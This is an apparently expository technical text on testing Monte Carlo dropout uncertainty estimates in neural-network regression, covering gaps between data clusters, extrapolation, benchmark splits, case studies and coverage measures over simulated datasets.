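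Networks that apply dropout to their inputs are an exception at every depth. With a single input, a pass sets that input to zero with probability $p$. The network then returns the same number at both clusters, so it must be wrong at one of them if their targets differ. If neither width exceeds $\varepsilon$, the two mean predictions can differ by at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{2/p}$. If the mean predictions match targets of −1 and 1, the larger width must therefore be at least 0.16 at a dropout rate of 0.05, and at least 0.5 at a rate of 0.5. The network can't match a reference that fits both targets with smaller widths than these.

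The limit weakens quickly as inputs are added. For two arbitrary points, a pass is certain to give equal outputs only if it drops every input, which happens with probability $p^D$ for $D$ inputs. If the two points differ in only one input, the limit stays as strong as before. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation puts dropout before every weight layer, including the first, so a user who follows it literally gets a network that drops inputs.

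### Whether training finds such a network

A network that matches the reference is useful only if training produces it. Foong and colleagues measured the overconfidence ratio at the 300 points for networks with one to ten hidden layers. They adjusted the prior at each depth so that its standard deviation at the clusters stayed between 10 and 15.

Dropout was often overconfident by a factor of about ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them, and adding depth did not help. With the second, narrower prior, the underconfidence at the clusters worsened as depth increased.

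They also tried five-dimensional inputs, with clusters in random positions and data drawn from the Gaussian process itself. With one hidden layer, dropout often gave lower uncertainty between the clusters than at them, which is possible when the variance is convex. With three hidden layers, it either underestimated the uncertainty in the gap or gave as much uncertainty at the data as in the gap.

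The failure could occur because the optimiser never reaches a good solution that the training objective would favour. To check, Foong and colleagues started from a good solution. They took a network with two hidden layers of 50 units and spent 50,000 steps fitting its mean and variance to the reference, including the peak in variance in the gap. They then moved gradually to the ordinary dropout objective, in stages of 10,000 steps, and finished with 100,000 steps on that objective alone. The network lost its uncertainty in the gap, so they concluded that the objective is at least partly the cause of the failure.

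The construction from the proof suggests a reason. Dropout training minimises the expected squared error at the training points plus a weight decay penalty. Neither term includes the width in the gap. The pair of opposing units contributes nothing to the mean prediction, so shrinking its output weights lowers the weight decay penalty, and also lowers the expected error if the pair adds any width at the data. Training should therefore remove the units that produce the peak. With a fixed dropout rate, the entropy term is constant, so it does not favour keeping them.

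This may not be the whole explanation, because the same experiment gave the same result for the mean-field approximation, which gives each weight an independent Gaussian and has an objective that does reward spread.

Other groups have found similar behaviour in dropout networks. In *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato (2020) trained dropout networks with one, two and three hidden layers on five one-dimensional datasets, and none showed uncertainty between clusters. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) calls dropout unjustifiably certain on the two-cluster dataset and presents a method whose uncertainty does widen there. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) reports that the width of the uncertainty estimates stayed flat across a hole in two-dimensional data, where the errors were large.

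Some evidence suggests that depth can help a related method. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a three-layer mean-field network with 100 units per layer showed significant uncertainty in the gap, though less than HMC did. This is a single example without dropout, but it is a good reason to test the actual network before assuming that it fails.

Ensembles can also fail this test. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of ten networks lost its uncertainty between the clusters of a synthetic regression problem. The uncertainty of Antorán and colleagues' ensembles did widen between clusters in one dimension and on one of two two-dimensional datasets, but not on the other. The position of the clusters clearly matters, so a network that appears to pass on one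 arrangement needs testing on others. The exception is a one-hidden-layer ReLU network that doesn't drop its inputs. Its uncertainty cannot peak between the clusters in any arrangement, so an apparent peak larger than the sampling error means a bug in the code.

### Holding out the middle of a real dataset

Researchers usually compare methods on the UCI benchmarks, a set of public regression datasets, with test points chosen at random from each dataset. Nearly every test point then has training points around it, so a method can score well even if its uncertainty estimates don't widen in gaps between groups of data.

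Foong, Li and colleagues designed "gap splits" to fix this. For each input variable, they sort the data by its value, hold out the middle third as the test set and train on the outer two thirds, so a dataset with eight inputs has eight splits. A good method should score well on the random splits and avoid disastrous scores on the gap splits.

The gap splits exposed failures that the random splits had not. On Naval, a ship-propulsion dataset, the average test log-likelihood of the mean-field approximation with one hidden layer of ReLU units fell from 6.04 on the random splits to −1,962 on the gap splits. With conventional training it fell from 5.75 to −886, and with the linearised Laplace approximation, a classical alternative, it fell from 6.40 to only −15.7.

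They did not test dropout, but Antorán and colleagues did, after an automatic search for the best dropout rate, weight decay and depth. Four of their nine datasets show the range of results:

| Dataset | Log-likelihood, random splits | Log-likelihood, gap splits | Error, random splits | Error, gap splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval | 5.43 | −523.9 | 0.001 | 0.034 |
| Energy | −0.98 | −8.10 | 0.57 | 2.87 |
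| Concrete | −3.05 | −5.17 | 4.61 | 7.06 |
| Kin8nm | 1.23 | 1.22 | 0.070 | 0.071 |

The errors are root mean squared errors in each dataset's units. On Kin8nm, the held-out middle was no harder to predict than a random sample, so the split didn't test the width of the uncertainty estimates.

The Naval score depends on both the predicted mean and the width of the prediction interval, and a rough calculation separates their effects. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.0011 has a log-likelihood of 5.43 when its errors are about as large as it predicts. If that standard deviation stayed the same in the gap while the errors rose to 0.034, the score would be about −507, which is close to the reported −523.9. So the errors apparently rose about thirtyfold while the prediction intervals hardly widened. The calculation is approximate because the results differed greatly between splits (the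 standard deviation was 570), and a single average doesn't show that variation.

Dropout did worse on these splits than conventional training, which scored −60.5, and an ensemble, which scored −4.6. Part of the difference comes from the mean prediction, because the conventional network's error was only 0.020. Log-likelihood alone can't show this, so a tester should record the error and the average dropout width separately, in both the training and held-out regions, and compare how much each rises.

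If an input has no influence on the output, leaving out its middle values removes little information, so a sound method's uncertainty estimates need not widen in the gap. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) therefore makes gaps only in inputs that correlate strongly with the output, such as the amount of cement in the Concrete data. An input can also matter without a strong linear correlation, so another check is whether the error rises in the held-out region.

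### Choosing data by dropout width

In active learning, a program decides which inputs to label next, usually those where the model is most uncertain. If the uncertainty estimates have the wrong widths, the program can choose poor training data. Foong and colleagues tested active learning on the Naval dataset, which has 11,934 points in 14 dimensions. The points form clusters and vary mostly along one direction, so many of them lie roughly between others.

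Each run began with five random labelled points. The program trained a model, added the unlabelled point with the largest variance, and retrained from scratch, 50 times over. For comparison, other runs added random points. The table gives the error on a separate test set, averaged over 20 runs, on a scale where always predicting the mean would score about 1:

| Hidden layers | Dropout, chosen by width | Dropout, random | Gaussian process, chosen by width | Gaussian process, random |
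|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

With one hidden layer, choosing by dropout's uncertainty estimates tripled the error compared with choosing at random, while choosing by the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates cut its error to a third. The Gaussian process is the infinitely wide limit of the same networks, so the model itself contains useful uncertainty that the dropout approximation loses.

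Dropout helped only with three hidden layers, where it reduced the error by about 12%. The difference of 0.05 is a little over twice its standard error, which is modest evidence given that four depths were tested. With two or four layers, the width was no better or worse a guide than chance.

The convexity theorem explains part of the one-layer result. A convex function over a set of points always takes its largest value at an outer point, so being surrounded by other points gave a point no advantage in the selection. This may exclude few points in 14 dimensions, because few are completely surrounded. Some of the points selected using dropout came from clusters near the centre. The mean-field approximation led to no selections from the clusters closest to the centre, which fits the gap explanation better.

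Dropout failed mainly because its width did not fall at clusters the program had already sampled heavily, so the program kept returning to them and missed others entirely. This is the same failure as in the previous section, and it happened even though the weight decay matched the prior. For 50 units and an output 1 away from the offset, the lower limit on the width is 0.032, about three times the assumed noise of 0.01.

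When active learning fails, a tester can identify the cause by recording the width of the uncertainty estimates at the labelled clusters after every few added points. If the estimates stay wide there, the network is failing to learn from new data. If they narrow there but are also narrow in the unlabelled regions between clusters, the network is failing to show uncertainty in the gap.

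## Testing beyond the range of the data

A sound method should usually become less certain as the input moves beyond the last training point, because the data limit the curve from only one side, rather than from both sides as in a gap. Even exact linear regression, whose interval can be narrowest in the middle of a gap, gives a wider interval here. The interval from a ReLU network with dropout often widens too, but how fast it widens depends on the network's weights and dropout rate, and may have little to do with how wrong its predictions are.

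### Procedure

1. Choose a function with known values everywhere and train the network on a bounded range of inputs, say −1 to 1.
2. Test at increasing distances, for example at 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 4 and 8, and at the same distances on the negative side. The near inputs matter most in practice, and the far ones show whether the network behaves as the theory below predicts. Scale the test inputs with the mean and standard deviation of the training inputs, because scaling them with their own would move them back into range.
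3. At each input, record the dropout width and the difference between the mean prediction and the true function, both without noise.
4. Repeat with new datasets and new random starting weights. A single error is a poor guide, since the predicted curve may happen to cross the true function at that input.
5. Plot the root mean squared error, the root mean squared width and the first divided by the second against distance, along with a reference width if there is one.

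If the error divided by the width stays near 1, the width predicts the size of the error well. If it rises to 4, the typical error is four times the width.

When a model has several inputs, a test point can fall outside the training range of one input or of all of them. It can also combine values that are each within range but never occur together in the training data, as in the pendulum experiment below.

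### Why the width grows in a straight line

For a network with one hidden ReLU layer and a single input, the variance formula from the gap test, with the usual rescaling, is

$$s(x)^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2\,\psi(u_i x + v_i)^2 .$$

Each unit has a kink where $u_i x + v_i = 0$. Past the last kink, no unit switches on or off any more. Call the set of units that are still active $A$. The ReLU leaves their values unchanged, so

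$$m(x) = b + \sum_{i\in A} w_i(u_i x + v_i), \qquad s(x) = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i\in A} w_i^2(u_i x + v_i)^2} .$$

The mean is now a straight line. The squared width is a quadratic in $x$, so the width itself approaches a straight line. Far enough out, the offsets no longer matter, and the ratio of the two settles to

$$\frac{s(x)}{|m(x)|} \;\to\; \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;\frac{\sqrt{\sum_A w_i^2u_i^2}}{\big|\sum_A w_iu_i\big|} .$$

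The limit depends only on the weights and the dropout rate $p$, not on the distance $x$. With $n$ active units, it is at least $\sqrt{p/((1-p)n)}$.

Depth doesn't change this, because each dropout pass through a deeper ReLU network also gives a straight line far enough from the data. As the distance grows, the ratio of the predictions' standard deviation to the absolute value of their mean approaches the same ratio for the slopes of those lines.

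Suppose ten units are active on the right, each with its kink at zero and a slope of 0.1, and the dropout rate is 0.1. The mean prediction is $x$ and the width is $0.105x$. Suppose also that the training inputs ran from 0 to 1, where the true function is exactly $x$. The table shows two ways in which the function might continue:

| Input | Width | Error if the function stays at 1 | Error ÷ width | Error if it rises as $x^2$ | Error ÷ width |
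|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 1 | 4.7 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 3 | 7.1 | 12 | 28 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 7 | 8.3 | 56 | 66 |

If the function continued as a straight line, the error would be zero. The uncertainty estimate has the same width however the function continues, because the training data are the same. Exact inference has this limitation too, but its width follows from a stated prior on how functions behave.

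Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved a similar result for two-class classifiers in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. An ordinary ReLU classifier becomes arbitrarily confident as its input moves away from the data. If the weights have a Gaussian distribution instead of fixed values, the score and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance, so the confidence approaches a limit that depends only on the mean and covariance of the weights. This limit is below 100%, but can be close to it.

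The same authors trace this to the finite number of units. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proposes an alternative with infinitely many ReLU units, their kinks spaced at regular intervals and continuing indefinitely. More units switch on as the input moves farther out, so the variance grows with the cube of the distance. Doubling the distance multiplies the standard deviation by 2.8, compared with 2 for a finite network.

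Dropout training tends to remove units that switch on only beyond the last training point. The data have no effect on these units' weights, so weight decay alone acts on them and shrinks them towards zero.

The result also depends on the choice of reference. The overconfidence ratio settles to a constant against a matched ReLU reference, whose standard deviation also grows with distance. The standard deviation of a Gaussian process with a radial kernel levels off, so a dropout network whose uncertainty keeps growing will eventually appear underconfident by comparison, no matter how overconfident it is near the data.

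### When the width does not follow the mean

If the slopes of the active units cancel in the mean, the prediction levels off while the width keeps growing, so the ratio has no finite limit. If no units are active, the network returns its output offset and the width is zero at any distance.

Both can happen with the same predictions. Suppose the true function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1, and the training inputs cover 0 to 2. Two small networks fit it perfectly with dropout off:

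$$\text{A: } 1 - \psi(1-x), \qquad \text{B: } \psi(x) - \psi(x-1) .$$

With a dropout rate of 0.1 on the hidden units, their widths are:

| Input | Prediction of both | Width of A | Width of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 3.54 |

Outside the data, the predictions of network B become very uncertain, while those of network A have no spread at all. Dropout training penalises variance at the training inputs, and B's variance, averaged over the range from 0 to 2, is nine times A's, so the objective favours A.

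Saturating units such as tanh are another exception. Far from the data each one is close to 1 or −1, so the width levels off at

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2} .$$

For 50 tanh units with output weights of size 0.2 and a dropout rate of 0.1, the dropout width is 0.47 at any large distance. This is why the tanh band stayed bounded in the carbon dioxide example. Gal and Ghahramani suggest cosine units for users who expect a smooth function and growing uncertainty far from the data. But a cosine never exceeds 1 either, so with one hidden layer the dropout width has the same upper limit. There is also no particular reason for it to be larger outside the data than inside.

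### Two small experiments that disagree

Postels and colleagues found that the uncertainty estimates widened outside the training range. Their training inputs ran from 0 to 20, and the targets were the sine of the input plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. They used a network with three hidden layers of 100 units and ran 100 passes with a dropout rate of 0.1 on test inputs inside and outside the range. They call the widening characteristic of epistemic uncertainty.

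The text of their paper puts the dropout before the last hidden layer, but the figure's caption puts it before the last layer. The caption is probably right, because they say their calculated variance is exact for this network, which would not generally be true if another non-linear layer followed the dropout. In that case the variance formula above applies directly, with the outputs of the last hidden layer in place of $\psi(u_ix+v_i)$. If those units are ReLUs, their outputs become straight lines far from the data, so the theory predicts the rise for nearly any dataset.

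They also offer an explanation for why the width should be informative. Training with dropout teaches a network to compensate for the dropped units on the training data, and nothing teaches it to do so elsewhere. That is a good reason for the width to be small among the data, but it doesn't guarantee a large width elsewhere, as network A shows.

Djupskås and colleagues, whose dropout width stayed nearly constant while both Bayesian references widened, used a sine wave plus a random quadratic as the true function,

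$$f(x) = \sin(4x) + r_0 + r_1x + \big(r_2 + \tfrac12\big)x^2 ,$$

with each $r$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. They trained on 15, 50 and 150 points, with a gap between −0.5 and 0.5. More points improved the mean predictions of all three models. But at every sample size, the dropout width was about the same among the data, in the gap and beyond the range, and it was sometimes lower away from the data than among them.

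The width of the dropout uncertainty estimate was also constant in two dimensions, for a network with two hidden layers of 124 units each. The dropout network was trained on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500, which made the two fit about equally well.

The designs differ in ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | Postels and colleagues | Djupskås and colleagues, one dimension |
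|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | 0 to 20 | −1 to −0.5 and 0.5 to 1 |
| Hidden layers | Three of 100 units | Two of 32 ReLU units |
| Dropout | Rate 0.1, in one place | Rate 0.15, on both hidden layers |
| Width beyond the data | Rose | Roughly constant |

Distance may be part of the reason. Djupskås and colleagues drew inputs from −1.3 to 1.3, so their test seems to have gone only 0.3 past the data on each side. If a network's kinks lie near the origin, straight-line growth widens the band by about 30% between 1 and 1.3, which is easy to miss on a plot. Both groups plot the widths but give no numbers at particular distances, so this is only a possibility. Even if it is right, the dropout network would still fall short, since the Bayesian widths rose visibly over the same distance.

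Djupskås and colleagues then pooled the passes of networks trained from different starting weights. The pooled width rose in the gap and beyond the data, much as the Bayesian widths did. The variance of pooled passes is the average dropout variance plus the variance between the networks' mean predictions. For example, suppose the dropout width is 0.1 everywhere, and the networks' means differ with a standard deviation of 0.02 among the data and 0.3 beyond them. The pooled width is then 0.102 among the data and 0.316 beyond them, and the rise comes from the differences between networks. In the actual experiment, the shape was even closer to the Bayesian one when they trained the networks without dropout, which also suggests that these differences cause the rise. This method requires training several networks.

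They limit their conclusion to the method as they implemented and evaluated it, and say that further experiments are needed before anyone can fully reject it. One of their complaints, that dropout's variance did not resemble the noise in the data, is unfair because the dropout width does not include observation noise and should not match it.

### The pendulum experiment

A larger experiment shows how a network can learn its task well and lose nearly all its dropout width. Caldeira and Nord (2020), in *Deeply Uncertain*, trained networks to estimate the gravitational acceleration $g$ from simulated pendulum measurements. For small swings,

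$$g = 4\pi^2\frac{L}{T^2} ,$$

where $L$ is the length of the pendulum and $T$ is the time it takes to swing back and forth. The network received 13 inputs: the length, ten measurements of the period, and the mass and the largest angle, which have no effect on the answer.

The training set had 90,000 examples, with $g$ between 5 and 15 m/s² and lengths between 0.2 and 0.8 metres. The length measurements had 2% noise, while the noise in the period varied by pendulum from 1% to 20%. Caldeira and Nord chose this wide range after finding that with noise of 1% to 5%, every method learned a single relative noise level for all pendulums. They warn that the usual calibration plots can look very good even when this happens.

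The test compared a deep ensemble, a Bayesian network trained with a variational approximation, and Concrete Dropout, which learns its dropout rates. Each method used three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units and made ten predictions per input, each consisting of a mean and an estimate of the noise. The standard deviation of the ten means served as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Concrete Dropout learned dropout rates below 0.0001 in every layer, and its epistemic uncertainty was zero for most test inputs, inside and outside the training range. With 300 hidden units and a rate of 0.0001, the chance that ten passes drop no hidden unit is $0.9999^{3000}$, or about 74%. When no unit is dropped, the ten predictions are identical and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. This happens more often at lower rates.

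In one test Caldeira and Nord lengthened the pendulums and adjusted the periods to match, so that $g$ stayed between 5 and 15. They compared the share of test points inside each prediction interval with the share that should be there, for intervals of every level. The area between the resulting curve and the ideal diagonal is the miscalibration, which is 0 for perfect intervals and 0.5 at worst. These are averages over six runs:

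| Length of pendulum | Concrete Dropout | Deep ensemble | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.8 m (training range) | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.035 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 m | 0.07 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| 1.2 to 1.6 m | 0.21 | 0.035 | 0.067 |

Concrete Dropout was the best calibrated method inside the range and clearly the worst outside it. Its mean squared error in range was 0.50, against 0.49 for the ensemble. A tester who looked only at data like the training data would have had no warning of the failure outside the range, and might have picked Concrete Dropout for its calibration.

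The miscalibration scores are hard to picture. If errors are Gaussian and a factor $k$ larger than predicted at every input, the miscalibration is

$$\frac12 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac1k .$$

A score of 0.21 then corresponds to errors about twice as large as predicted, and 0.07 to errors about 25% larger. These scores are for full prediction intervals, which include a noise estimate that hides part of the failure. The dropout width alone was zero for most inputs, so dividing the error by it gives no finite value.

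The ensemble's score improved slightly just outside the range, but its epistemic uncertainty may not have been more accurate there. Intervals that are a little too wide within the range become better calibrated outside it if the errors grow to match their width.

In the other test, the lengths stayed in range but $g$ went above 15. All three methods predicted values near the top of the training range and never above it, although nothing in the networks imposed such a limit. The epistemic uncertainty of the ensemble and the Bayesian network rose slowly, and by far less than the errors.

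These pendulums were new only in their combination of length and period, so a check on the range of each input would not have caught them. With a length of 0.5 metres and $g$ of 20, the period is 0.99 seconds, which is within the training range of 0.73 to 2.51 seconds.

Some of the test inputs from beyond the training range resembled inputs the network had been trained on. At the highest noise level, the average of ten period measurements is typically off by about 6%, which is enough to make a pendulum with $g$ of 15 look like one with $g$ of 17. The training data therefore included inputs like these, always with a target of 15 or less, and the network learned to predict values in that range. For values of $g$ only slightly above 15, there is little reason to expect the method to report high uncertainty, and the fault lies in assuming that the training set is representative. This explanation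 becomes weaker as $g$ rises.

### Confidence inside the data and spread outside it

Caldeira and Nord don't consider the tiny dropout rates unreasonable. The training set was large and the task was fairly simple, so the epistemic uncertainty should be very low inside the range of the training data. But the same rates apply outside the range too. Reducing the rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 divides $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ by 33. In a network with one hidden layer and unchanged weights, this divides the width of the uncertainty estimate by the same factor at every input.

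Exact inference can narrow its uncertainty among the data without narrowing it equally far away. Suppose the reference width is 0.1 among the data and 0.5 at some distant input. A hundred times as much data from the same range might reduce the first width to 0.01 and leave the second almost unchanged. A dropout network that starts with the same two widths and adapts only by lowering its rate will end with 0.01 and 0.05, so its width will be correct among the data but ten times too small at the distant input.

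A wide enough network with two hidden layers could make up for the lower rate by increasing the spread outside the range of the data. But, as in the gap, the training objective does not reward a larger spread there, and the two ramp networks show that it can favour a smaller one.

A fixed dropout rate avoids the collapse but can leave the width too large where data are plentiful. A tester should therefore run the growing-sample test and the out-of-range test on the same networks. A network that learns its dropout rates may pass the first test and fail the second because its rates have fallen so low. Recording the learned rates and the fraction of forward passes in which no unit drops out makes this failure easy to recognise.

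### Soil samples and shifted benchmarks

Huang, Padarian and colleagues (2025), in *Using Monte Carlo conformal prediction to evaluate the uncertainty*, trained a network to estimate the clay content of soil from its measured infrared spectrum. They trained it only on samples with less than 40% clay and tested it on 3,686 samples with more. The network had four convolutional layers with a dropout rate of 0.2, and the 90% intervals ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the predictions from 100 passes.

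| | Less than 40% clay | More than 40% clay |
|---|---|---|
| Average width of the 90% interval, in percentage points of clay | 5.56 | 6.90 |
| Root mean squared error, in percentage points | 3.39 | 9.65 |
| Samples inside the interval | 74% | 11% |

The intervals widened by about a quarter while the errors nearly tripled. For a Gaussian, a 90% interval 5.56 wide implies a standard deviation of 1.69. The typical error was already twice the implied standard deviation inside the range, and it was 4.6 times the implied standard deviation outside. Part of the shortfall in coverage inside the range comes from the mistake described in the first section, since percentiles of the passes leave out the observation noise, but that cannot explain the fall in coverage from 74% to 11%.

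Most predictions for the clay-rich soils were below 40%, so the network stayed within the range of its training targets, as the pendulum networks did. The true values were usually above the interval, and a modestly wider interval around such a low prediction would still have missed them.

Huang and colleagues also tried conformal prediction, which uses the errors on a separate set of samples to choose intervals with the right coverage. Widening the dropout intervals this way raised coverage inside the range to 91%, but coverage outside the range was still only 26%. The method guarantees coverage only for samples like those used to adjust the intervals.

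An earlier study from the same group had a more favourable result. According to Huang and colleagues, Padarian and co-workers trained a network in 2022 to predict organic carbon in European soils with less than 20% carbon, then tested it on soils with more. The dropout intervals were five times wider on the carbon-rich soils and widened much more than intervals from bootstrapping, which trains many networks on random resamples of the data. Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, cite this as evidence that dropout gives "substantially wider and more reliable prediction intervals" outside the training range.

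"Wider" fits the account by Huang and colleagues, but "more reliable" needs a caveat. They report that the 90% intervals from both methods contained less than 80% of the observations, and they describe both as overconfident. A fivefold widening still meets the standard that the width should increase away from the data.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies to the spectra. Organic soils have spectra quite unlike those of mineral soils, whereas the spectra of clay-rich soils look more like those in the training set. This makes sense because the dropout width depends only on the input. A sample with an unusual target but a familiar-looking spectrum is therefore unlikely to get a much wider estimate.

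A quicker test is to artificially shift the inputs of benchmark datasets. Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, used ten public regression datasets and moved every input by about four standard deviations. They measured how strongly each method's uncertainty correlated with a label of 0 for original points and 1 for shifted ones. Their own method, which scores how often each unit's activity level occurred on known data, had the highest correlation on six of the ten datasets, ahead of MC dropout and an ensemble of ten networks.

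The ranking changed when Franke and colleagues correlated the uncertainty with squared errors on ordinary test points. The new method had the lowest correlation on seven of the ten datasets. They present this as an advantage because their score responds to unfamiliar inputs and not to other sources of error, but it is a drawback for a user who wants to know how large the error will be.

Correlation with a label of 0 or 1 also gives a lower score to a width that correctly keeps growing with distance, because that width varies among the shifted points. A perfect score goes to a method that returns exactly 0 for familiar inputs and 1 for all others. MC dropout was at a further disadvantage because it used only ten passes per input, which gives each width a sampling error of about 24%.

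Shifted inputs have no known correct output, so a tester cannot calculate the error and divide it by the width. Tests on these inputs can show that the width rises, but not whether it rises enough. A tester can check both by holding back real samples from one end of the range, as the soil studies did.

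## Testing coverage on many simulated datasets

Most published checks of dropout intervals count how many points in one held-out test set fall inside the intervals. A network can pass this check even if its dropout intervals are the wrong width at almost every input. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021) explain why in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* and recommend measuring coverage over many simulated datasets instead.

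### The usual benchmark

Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015) introduced the standard way of using the UCI datasets in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*. They took ten datasets, ranging from 308 yacht measurements to 515,345 songs, and randomly chose 90% of each for training and 10% for testing. They scaled the data and trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units for 40 epochs. Then they computed the root mean squared error and the average log-likelihood on the test points. They repeated this for 20 random splits, but used larger networks and fewer splits for the two biggest datasets.

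Gal and Ghahramani used the same setup for MC dropout, and later papers measure coverage on the same datasets. For example, *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020) averages the coverage of 95% prediction intervals over each test set.

The benchmark makes methods easy to compare, but it is a weak test of epistemic uncertainty. Nobody knows the true function behind a real dataset, so a tester can only check prediction intervals against noisy observations. Random splits also leave few gaps in the training data, which is why Foong, Li and colleagues designed their gap splits. 20 splits are also much less informative than 20 datasets, because any two of the training sets share about 90% of their points.

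### Four measures of coverage

A tester can count how often intervals contain new observations or how often they contain the true function. Either count can be an average over the inputs of one test set, or an average over many datasets at a single input. Sluijterman and colleagues name the four combinations:

| | Averaged over inputs, one dataset | At one input, many datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction interval contains the observation | PICP | PICF |
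| Confidence interval contains the true function | CICP | CICF |

The measures in the right-hand column are the useful ones. If $C_j(x)$ is the confidence interval at input $x$ after training on dataset $j$, and there are $J$ datasets, the coverage of the true function $f$ at $x$ is

$$c(x) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) \in C_j(x)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For a prediction interval from $L_j$ to $R_j$, the tester doesn't need to draw any test observations. With Gaussian noise of known standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that a new observation falls inside is

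$$\Phi\Big(\frac{R_j - f(x)}{\sigma}\Big) - \Phi\Big(\frac{L_j - f(x)}{\sigma}\Big),$$

and the average of this over the datasets is the coverage. If the true value is 0, the noise is 0.2 and the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.5, the probability is 0.835.

Sluijterman (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Machine Learning Models*, illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who gives 90% intervals for tomorrow's temperature. The intervals could contain the actual temperature 85% of the time in winter and 95% in summer, which averages to about 90% over the year, so anyone planning a winter trip needs the winter figure.

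### Why one dataset is not enough

Suppose the true function is $f(x) = ax$ and the model is a straight line through the origin, so $a$ is the only unknown. Suppose also that the true value of $a$ is 2 and that its estimate has a standard error of 0.1. A 95% confidence interval for $a$ extends 0.196 either side of the estimate, and multiplying its ends by $x$ gives the interval for $f(x)$.

| Estimate of $a$ | Interval for $a$ | Interval for $f(3) = 6$ | Interval for $f(0.5) = 1$ | Coverage on this dataset |
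|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 1.954 to 2.346 | 5.86 to 7.04 | 0.98 to 1.17 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 2.054 to 2.446 | 6.16 to 7.34 | 1.03 to 1.22 | 0% |

If the interval for $a$ contains 2, the interval for $f(x)$ contains the true value at every input. Otherwise, the interval for $f(x)$ misses everywhere except at $x = 0$, where it has no width. The coverage on one dataset is therefore 1 or 0, even though the method is perfectly calibrated. More test points from the same dataset would not change this, so a tester would have to collect new data and refit many times to see that the interval is right in 95% of cases.

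Neural networks are more flexible, so their errors at distant inputs are less strongly correlated, but errors at nearby inputs still tend to have the same sign. Prediction intervals are less affected because each observation has its own noise, but the effect can still be large. Sluijterman fitted a straight line to 25 points, built an exact 80% prediction interval and measured its coverage on 500 test points. Over 500 repetitions, the coverage ranged from 58% to 92%. The limited number of test points contributes a standard error of only 1.8 percentage points, so most of this range comes from the training data.

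Evaluations of this kind still appear. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares MC dropout with an ensemble of ten networks for predicting how a car's bumper beam deforms. It measures coverage as the percentage of 101 time steps at which the true displacement of one point on the beam lies within two standard deviations of the prediction. The displacement changes little from one step to the next, so the 101 steps provide far fewer than 101 independent checks.

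### Errors that cancel

A prediction interval combines the dropout width with a noise estimate, and an error in one can offset an error in the other. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the network's mean prediction varies around the true function with a standard deviation of 0.05 from one dataset to the next. The correct total is $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.05^2}$, or 0.206. Three networks could all reach it:

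| Dropout width | Noise estimate | Coverage of 95% prediction interval | Coverage of 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.141 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.200 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.206 | 95% | 30% |

Tuning makes this kind of cancellation likely. MC dropout has two settings that affect the prediction interval, the noise precision $\tau$ and the dropout rate $p$. Sluijterman and colleagues trained on 80% of the training data and searched by hand for the pair of values that gave 68% prediction intervals the right coverage on the other 20%. They note that such a search can reach almost any target. Many pairs fit equally well because the search adjusts two settings to match one number, the average coverage. If the test set resembles the training set, all of these pairs will also do well on the test set. The search can therefore make up for a dropout width that is too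 small by raising the noise estimate.

Errors at different inputs can also cancel. Suppose the noise standard deviation is 0.1 at half the inputs and 0.3 at the other half, the mean prediction is exact, and the model assumes constant noise. A prediction interval extending 0.384 either side of the mean contains practically all the observations in the low-noise half and 80% in the high-noise half. Average coverage is 90%, as intended for a 90% interval, but the interval is more than twice as wide as necessary in the low-noise half and too narrow in the high-noise half. The pendulum calibration scores were averages of this kind. *Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (2026), which measures the average test-set coverage of MC dropout over 20 repetitions, warns that mean coverage and mean width give no information about coverage at particular inputs.

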